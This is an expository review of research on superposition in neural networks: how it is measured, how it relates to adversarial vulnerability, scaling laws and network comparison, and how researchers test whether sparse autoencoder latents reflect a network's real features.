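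Yıldırım cites two 2026 studies, by Mishra and by Divo and colleagues, that found interpretable latents in the Chronos family of forecasting models, which are larger than PatchTST and trained on many kinds of data. These findings don't contradict the PatchTST result, because an SAE can find interpretable latents in a layer without superposition. A natural next test would be to repeat the comparison of dictionary sizes on Chronos, which would show whether its forecasts depend on more features than PatchTST's do.

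## How is the amount of superposition measured, and what does it affect?

The most direct measure of superposition is the number of features that a readout can recover from a layer, divided by the layer's width. Shi and colleagues call this ratio the packing degree. It depends on the type of readout, the inputs and the tolerated error. For two rare features stored as h = f₁ − f₂, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU readout. With linear readouts and an error tolerance below one half, it is 0, because no linear readout recovers either feature within that tolerance.

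Researchers can calculate the packing degree only if they know the features. The superposition index and Welch-normalized overlap from the study of graph networks also require a list of concept directions. Most trained networks don't come with such a list. Counting the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reveal the number of features, because the researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has.

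### An effective number of features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues propose a count based on how active each latent is. They add up a latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Dividing F by the layer's width gives the number of effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as superposition.

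If n latents have equal shares, the effective number of features, F, equals n. Three latents with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give an F of about 2.83, or 1.41 effective features per neuron in a two-neuron layer. Latents that never activate add nothing to F, so a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily increase it.

F gives little weight to rare features, so it is not a literal count of features. Suppose a layer of 50 neurons represents 100 features. Ten of them each account for 9% of the total activation, and the other 90 share the remaining 10%. F is then about 17, or 0.34 per neuron, which suggests no superposition even though there are twice as many features as neurons.

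The count can also be too high. A two-neuron layer with two perpendicular features has no superposition. But if the SAE learns a third latent for the combination of both features, and all three latents have equal shares, the measure gives 1.5. The formula doesn't use the latents' directions, so it doesn't measure whether they overlap.

### What the count finds

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. They trained an SAE on each model and found a correlation of 0.94 between the SAE's feature count and a count calculated from the model's weights. The SAE's count therefore ranks toy models well, though a count that was always double the correct value would have the same correlation.

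The result also depends on the SAE's sparsity penalty. For a 64-neuron network trained on a simple logic task, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was 0.1 or more. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, probably because the SAE kept splitting features. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under the same SAE settings. Even this doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because doubling all of a network's activations has the same effect as halving the penalty.

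Some of the comparisons fit the theory well. Transformers that reverse short sequences had about 12 effective features, and those that sort them had about 10. When the researchers compressed these models below that many dimensions, performance collapsed and the number of effective features did not exceed the number of dimensions. Such tasks probably require most features on every input, which leaves little of the sparsity that superposition relies on.

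Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the measured number of features by up to half in small networks. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks trained with dropout spread each feature over several neurons as a backup, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout makes neurons harder to interpret while reducing superposition.

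In the language model Pythia-70M, the number of effective features was highest in an early MLP. The paper gives this number as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, or about 11 and 20 per dimension. Either figure would suggest strong superposition, but the researchers used only one dictionary size for each layer, so they could not check whether the count levelled off with larger dictionaries.

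### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Superposition could make such changes easier to find. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. Raising each of the others by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the first feature's reading, although its own value hasn't changed. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can look for an input that does.

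Elhage and colleagues found that toy models become more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they store more features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this to real networks, because adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks affect each other, using toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the models represented more of them and small attacks did more damage, apart from a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs made the models represent fewer features at the same sparsity. These models were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

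Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition in the image classifier ResNet18, so they used the SAE's reconstruction error as a proxy. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They could think of no cause other than reduced superposition, but robust training might instead make a network ignore fine detail, leaving fewer features to reconstruct. In a layer with 512 channels, 100 perpendicular features would be easier to reconstruct than 400, even though neither set would be in superposition.

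Attacks also activated more latents. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active latents rose from 126 to 351 under an attack refined in many small steps, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. Interference could cause this increase, but SAEs may also activate more latents on any input that differs from their training data.

### Predicting attacks from the geometry

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must compress the evidence into a narrow layer before choosing. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's choice without changing the correct class.

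To make the network choose class t over class s, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to ⟨wᵢ, wₜ − wₛ⟩, where the w's are the class directions. Suppose an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2 in a network with five classes. The relative changes depend on the geometry:

| Arrangement | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
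| all at right angles | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pentagon, numbered in order | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |

In the pentagon, the attack mostly changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which are unrelated to its goal. This might explain why real attacks often look like noise.

Attacks found by a standard search had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. This is limited evidence that overlap between class directions causes the vulnerability, because in a linear network the search should find the direction given by the formula whether or not they overlap. In a better test, the layer had one dimension per class, so each class had its own direction, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

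The geometry can also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Two networks whose class directions differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the transfer rate to 33%. Cyclic correlations, which made every network arrange its classes in nearly the same way, raised it to 98%.

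For a more realistic test, the researchers put a narrow layer before the final step of a vision transformer. They used the class weight vectors to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because any change to a two-dimensional vector moves all ten scores in a related way.

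Transformers without the narrow layer showed a similar pattern. Stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions that held most of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes may matter more in some networks.

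### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Bereska and colleagues found that training a network to resist attacks can raise or lower their count of effective features. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, this training should reduce superposition. In small image classifiers, it raised the count to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The count tended to rise in wider networks and fall in narrower ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose as much as fourfold in late ones.

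They suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some. This is good evidence against the idea that robust training always reduces the number of features, but weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes vulnerability. A layer that went from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per neuron, for example, would still have no superposition by this measure. A network could also gain features while arranging them so that attacks do less damage.

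The apparent conflict with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result may come from the measures, since reconstruction error and the entropy-based count are both indirect. The two groups also used different image collections. A much better test would be to change the overlap between a trained network's features without changing the features themselves, but Gorton and Lewis note that they have no method for this.

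### Scaling laws

The prediction loss of language models falls roughly as a power law with model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition explains part of this pattern. They gave the features of a toy model different frequencies and used weight decay to control how many features it represented.

With little superposition, a layer of width m represents only the most frequent features, and the loss comes from the ones it leaves out. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/mᵃ⁻¹. For a = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

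With strong superposition, the layer represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When the features far outnumber the layer's m dimensions, the packing bound implies that their average squared overlap is at least about 1/m. The loss then also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though the loss fell faster when the frequencies dropped off steeply.

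Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activation vector into token scores. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, and published results for the Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88.

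The overlap result is not very informative, because randomly chosen directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss result is more interesting, but wider models usually have more layers, and the theory leaves out the loss that comes from processing in those layers. The theory also covers only tokens at the output, not the more abstract features inside the model. Training language models of the same size with different amounts of superposition would test the explanation more directly.

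### Comparing two networks

Researchers often compare two networks by giving them the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they calculate how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of inputs within each network, then correlate the two sets of similarities. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works similarly. Overlap between features can change both scores, although rotating one network's activation vectors does not.

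Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied two networks that represent the same features along different directions. For uncorrelated features with equal variance and many inputs, they proved that RSA and the linear form of CKA both approach

Σ GᵢⱼHᵢⱼ / √(Σ Gᵢⱼ² × Σ Hᵢⱼ²),

where Gᵢⱼ is the inner product between the directions of features i and j in the first network and Hᵢⱼ is the same quantity in the second.

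The score can be misleading because it can be lower for two networks with identical features than for two that share only some of their features. Suppose two networks both store features 1, 2 and 3 in two dimensions. The first puts features 1 and 2 in opposite directions and gives feature 3 its own axis, while the second puts features 2 and 3 in opposite directions and gives feature 1 its own axis. The numerator is 3 and both sums of squares are 5, so the score is 0.6. Two networks that each store three features at right angles, with only two features in common, score 0.67.

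The same reversal occurred in simulations with 1,000 features per network. When the layer is narrow and the networks use unrelated random directions, the score is roughly the layer's width divided by the number of features. Two such networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would therefore score only about 0.09.

Comparing recovered latents avoids this problem if the recovery works. In simulations with 1,024 features, SAEs trained only on the activations restored most of the match, as long as the layers were wide enough for sparse recovery. For most pairs of layers from the vision models DINO and CLIP, one layer's latents predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. But Liu, Issa and colleagues had trained the vision-model SAEs to reconstruct each layer's activations from the other's latents, which gave the latents an advantage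 whether or not either layer was in superposition.

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained a separate SAE on each network, which is a fairer test. They compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for the best one-to-one match between units. SAE latents matched better than neurons in a late layer of ResNet50 and in both tested layers of a vision transformer, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. Unlike RSA and CKA, one-to-one matching is sensitive to rotation, so latents could match better even without superposition.

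Regression avoids the problem of rotation. With it, one network's SAE latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons, perhaps because the errors of the two SAEs add up.

Longon and colleagues also used the networks to predict activity in the human visual cortex. In the participant they report on in detail, replacing neurons with latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. Three other participants showed similar patterns. The SAEs were trained without brain data, so the latents may be closer than the raw activations to what the brain represents, whether or not superposition is the reason.

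## How can one tell whether a recovered feature is the network's own?

Much of the evidence from trained networks comes from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A latent can be easy to name, and even useful, without matching any feature of the network. To check for a match, researchers compare latents with random directions, with features they already know and with latents from other training runs. They have done most of this work on language models.

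### Random directions can look meaningful

A coordinate in a network can seem to represent different things depending on the text used to examine it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most activated single coordinates of the language model's final layer. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

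Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 coordinates and in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction have something in common.

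The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it makes sense that the coordinates did no better than random directions. But the result means that a convincing pattern in the top examples is weak evidence for a feature. Checking a label on a different collection of texts is an easy safeguard, and it would have ruled out all three descriptions of coordinate 221.

### Dictionaries with random directions

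Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much an SAE's scores depend on the directions it learns. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and restricted what some could learn. One version kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values while the encoder learned. Another froze the encoder instead. A "soft-frozen" version let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

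One of their tests edits facts. It copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of one latent at detecting a concept | Fact-editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
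| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen dictionary | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a test of automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90.

The soft-frozen results are less damaging than they look. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of up to 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of aligning exactly with a given feature, but it can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with one, which is substantial learning. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the maximum perpendicular component to 0.31, the fact-editing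 score fell to 0.68.

The fully frozen dictionary is a better test of random directions. It did much worse at editing facts but almost as well at detecting concepts. With so many latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance, so a good detection score is weak evidence that the directions are right.

Makelov and colleagues used a more demanding test in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). When GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a name, changing the names in the prompt changes both its activations and its answer. They tested whether editing a few latents can reproduce that effect. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random dictionaries did markedly worse than trained ones. Training therefore finds directions that matter to the network's computation, although some popular scores are nearly the same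 for trained and random dictionaries.

### Testing against known features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the directions. Nearly all of those directions belonged to frequent features. TopK SAEs recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200.

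This layer is unusually crowded. By the k·log(N/k) rule, 20 active features out of 3,200 need a width of about 100 times a constant of order one, so the layer has no spare width. Recovery rates may be higher in real layers, but these results show that SAEs with similar reconstruction errors can differ greatly in how many features they find.

Board games provide known features in a trained network. A transformer that learns to predict legal moves in chess or Othello has to keep track of the board, so researchers can compare its latents with the actual position. In a study described by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) selected latents with a precision of at least 95% for a property such as a knight on a particular square, then used them to reconstruct the board in new games. The best chess SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for SAEs trained on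 an untrained transformer.

Some of the SAEs' apparent success in early layers came from predicting pieces on their starting squares, which is easy to do without following the game. In layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52, but excluding those squares cut the score to 0.01. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the main benchmarks for language models.

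A latent may have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. In a toy setting described by Shi and colleagues, Bal (2026) matched 22 features to dictionary directions with cosine similarities above 0.9. For two of them, the latent never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, this happened for up to 17 features.

### Absorption without superposition

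Known features also help researchers work out which errors the training loss encourages. Absorption, in which a latent for a general property fails to activate on some specific cases, can lower the loss even when the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues derive this result, building on work by Chanin and colleagues (2025).

Suppose feature 1 means "this word starts with S" and feature 2 means "this is the word 'short'". Their directions, w₁ and w₂, are perpendicular unit vectors. Each feature has value 1 when present, and feature 2 never occurs without feature 1. The activation vector h is therefore w₁ + w₂ for "short", w₁ for other words that start with S, and zero for all other words.

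Consider an SAE with two latents,

z₁ = ReLU(⟨w₁ − δw₂, h⟩) and z₂ = √(1 + δ²) · ReLU(⟨w₂, h⟩),

whose dictionary directions are w₁ and (w₂ + δw₁)/√(1 + δ²), with δ between 0 and 1. For "short", the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

For other words that start with S, it is w₁. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sparsity penalty changes:

| δ | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Sum that the L1 penalty counts |
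|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

At δ = 0 the latents match the features exactly, and the penalty is at its highest. At δ = 1 the S latent does not activate on "short", even though the network still represents the word's first letter. The derivation shows that absorption is not evidence of superposition in the layer. It compares SAEs within only one family, however, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would absorb the feature.

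The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with S that did not activate on "short", although a latent for the word itself did. Removing the word latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 logits. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many SAEs, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and the tests covered only first letters.

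### Splitting and merging

Wide dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones. This may reveal finer detail in the network, but it can also happen when there is none. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features, each producing a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two. In GPT-2 small, they also found a simple two-way distinction, the position of a name in the sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts, and the groupings had no obvious meaning.

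Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding latents unlike any in the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed real information. Leask and colleagues also trained another SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four latents for each, which suggests that many of the original latents were combinations. The study did not test whether the network uses the parts separately.

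Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for two features at right angles, and feature 2 is present in half of the inputs that contain feature 1. If the latent contributes w₁ whenever feature 1 is present, the squared error is 0 without feature 2 and 1 with it, for an average of 0.5. If the latent contributes w₁ + 0.5w₂ instead, the error is 0.25 in both cases. Minimizing the reconstruction error therefore merges the features.

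Whether a merged latent is a mistake depends on whether the network itself merges the features. Toy models with too few dimensions merge strongly correlated features, so a dictionary that merged the same features would describe those models correctly.

### Do the same latents come back?

If a latent reflects the network, it should reappear when researchers train the SAE again. When Leask and colleagues compared two fairly small GPT-2 SAEs, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

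In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. All received the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. At the same cosine threshold, about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the repeatable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters.

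Testing repeatability also revealed a failure that automated interpretability scoring did not detect. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across runs, yet many latents received high interpretability scores.

The unstable latents lie in roughly the same subspace in every run, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this shared space differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Those features reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always did. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace has an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's width, so it is much less specific than a plane.

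A latent can recur across runs and still be wrong, because every run has the same sparsity penalty and could produce the same absorbed latent. Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In a basic SAE with an L1 penalty and sparsity similar to that of a TopK SAE, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that dictionaries can also be misleadingly repeatable because they share a starting point. Fel and colleagues had reported that archetypal SAEs, whose directions are averages of real activation vectors, were more stable than ordinary ones. But their archetypal dictionaries all started from the same k-means centres, so they were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the method from that of the starting point. The table shows one minus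 the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two runs, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

| Dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.07 | 0.11 |

With a shared start, ordinary SAEs were more repeatable than archetypal ones. In a separate test on Pythia, archetypal SAEs with random starts became similar to one another more slowly than ordinary ones did. The evidence covers only one layer of Pythia and, for DINOv2, only pictures of rabbits. It is also unclear how much the k-means start contributed to the archetypal SAE's much closer match with ResNet50's class directions.

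### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can also miss features altogether. Larger dictionaries usually leave a smaller error, but the improvement slows down. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025), as reported by Shi and colleagues, fitted the unexplained share of variance with

0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317,

where n is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, though that limit is an extrapolation.

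The SAEs' reconstruction error is systematic. A linear map from the original activation vector could predict the size of the error well (R² of 0.70 to 0.95) and its individual coordinates less well (0.15 to 0.72 on average). Larger and smaller SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same texts. The missing part may include rare features, curved features or information that is active on almost every input and so doesn't suit a sparse code.

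An SAE that explained 90% of the variance could still miss most of what affects a model's answer. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split concept vectors in a language model into two parts, one of which held only about 6–7% of the variance. Replacing this smaller part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger part did so in only 5%.

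### Curved features

SAEs assume that each feature has one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines quantities that Llama 3.1 8B seems to represent along curves or curved surfaces, including years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of latents that are active at every point on it, or with many latents that are each active on a short stretch.

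The five types of SAE tested mostly did something in between. They needed many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, and the latents' ranges overlapped. For calendar years, some latents represented the decade and others represented the last digit, so each last-digit latent was active once every ten years. Such a latent may fit the description "years ending in 7" perfectly without being a separate feature of the network.

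Bhalla and colleagues identified latents that belong to the same curve by looking at which ones were active together and which excluded each other. This grouped the latents for colours, days and temperatures much better than comparing their directions. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text.

They suggest that curves also explain why latents change between runs, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. This explanation doesn't work for a simple circle under the usual matching rule. If two SAEs each cover a circle with eight evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 22.5° of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine of at least 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.7. Unstable latents would have to come from shapes with more dimensions or mix a curve with other features.

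A circle does not prove that the network has a single curved feature either. In Prieto and colleagues' work, twelve separate month features formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving gradually from the average activation for Wednesday to that for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, but this could also happen if each day had its own direction.

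### Are labelled directions better?

If researchers already know which concept they want, they can use labelled examples to find a direction for it. Shi and colleagues report two large comparisons of this approach with SAEs. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma models and found that simple supervised methods detected them better than SAE latents did. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found that probes on SAE latents still did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations.

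Latents also did poorly at steering. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored 0.894, class-mean directions 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. Much of the problem seems to have been choosing the right latent. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose the latents, SAEs came close to a finetuning method but still scored below prompting.

These results are a good reason to prefer supervised methods for known concepts, but they are weak evidence about whether latents match the network's features. A probe can combine evidence from many correlated features, so it may detect a concept better than the network's own feature for it would.

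The main defence of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with a classifier that was supposed to recognize professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person read descriptions of 67 latents that influenced the classifier in Pythia-70M and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing random latents had no effect. But the person knew the task, so this isn't a full test of discovery. Neither Wu's nor Kantamneni's group measured how often SAEs reveal something useful and unexpected.

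### Controls outside language models

Besides the repeated training on DINOv2, researchers have run several of these controls on other networks, with mixed results. Randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet left most concepts without a detector, and shuffling the weights of the protein model ESM-2-8M removed every match with a Swiss-Prot concept. But directions recovered from an untrained ResNet50 were still clearer than neurons, and even untrained SAEs scored better on CLIP and DINOv2 when they were made larger. In the single-cell model Geneformer, turning down a transcription factor rarely changed the latents for its known targets.

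There is much less evidence on frozen dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with completely random ones, but only by looking at the images that activated selected latents. In two of the four layers, some trained latents were clearly more focused than random ones. In the other two, many were as hard to interpret as random ones. They did not score the latents or train SAEs with frozen directions on CLIP, so the comparison doesn't show how much learned directions improve the usual measures for image models.

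Image datasets could provide a natural test for absorption because many of their labels imply others. Every picture of a husky is also a picture of a dog, so researchers could check whether a "dog" latent fails to activate on huskies while the network still represents "dog".
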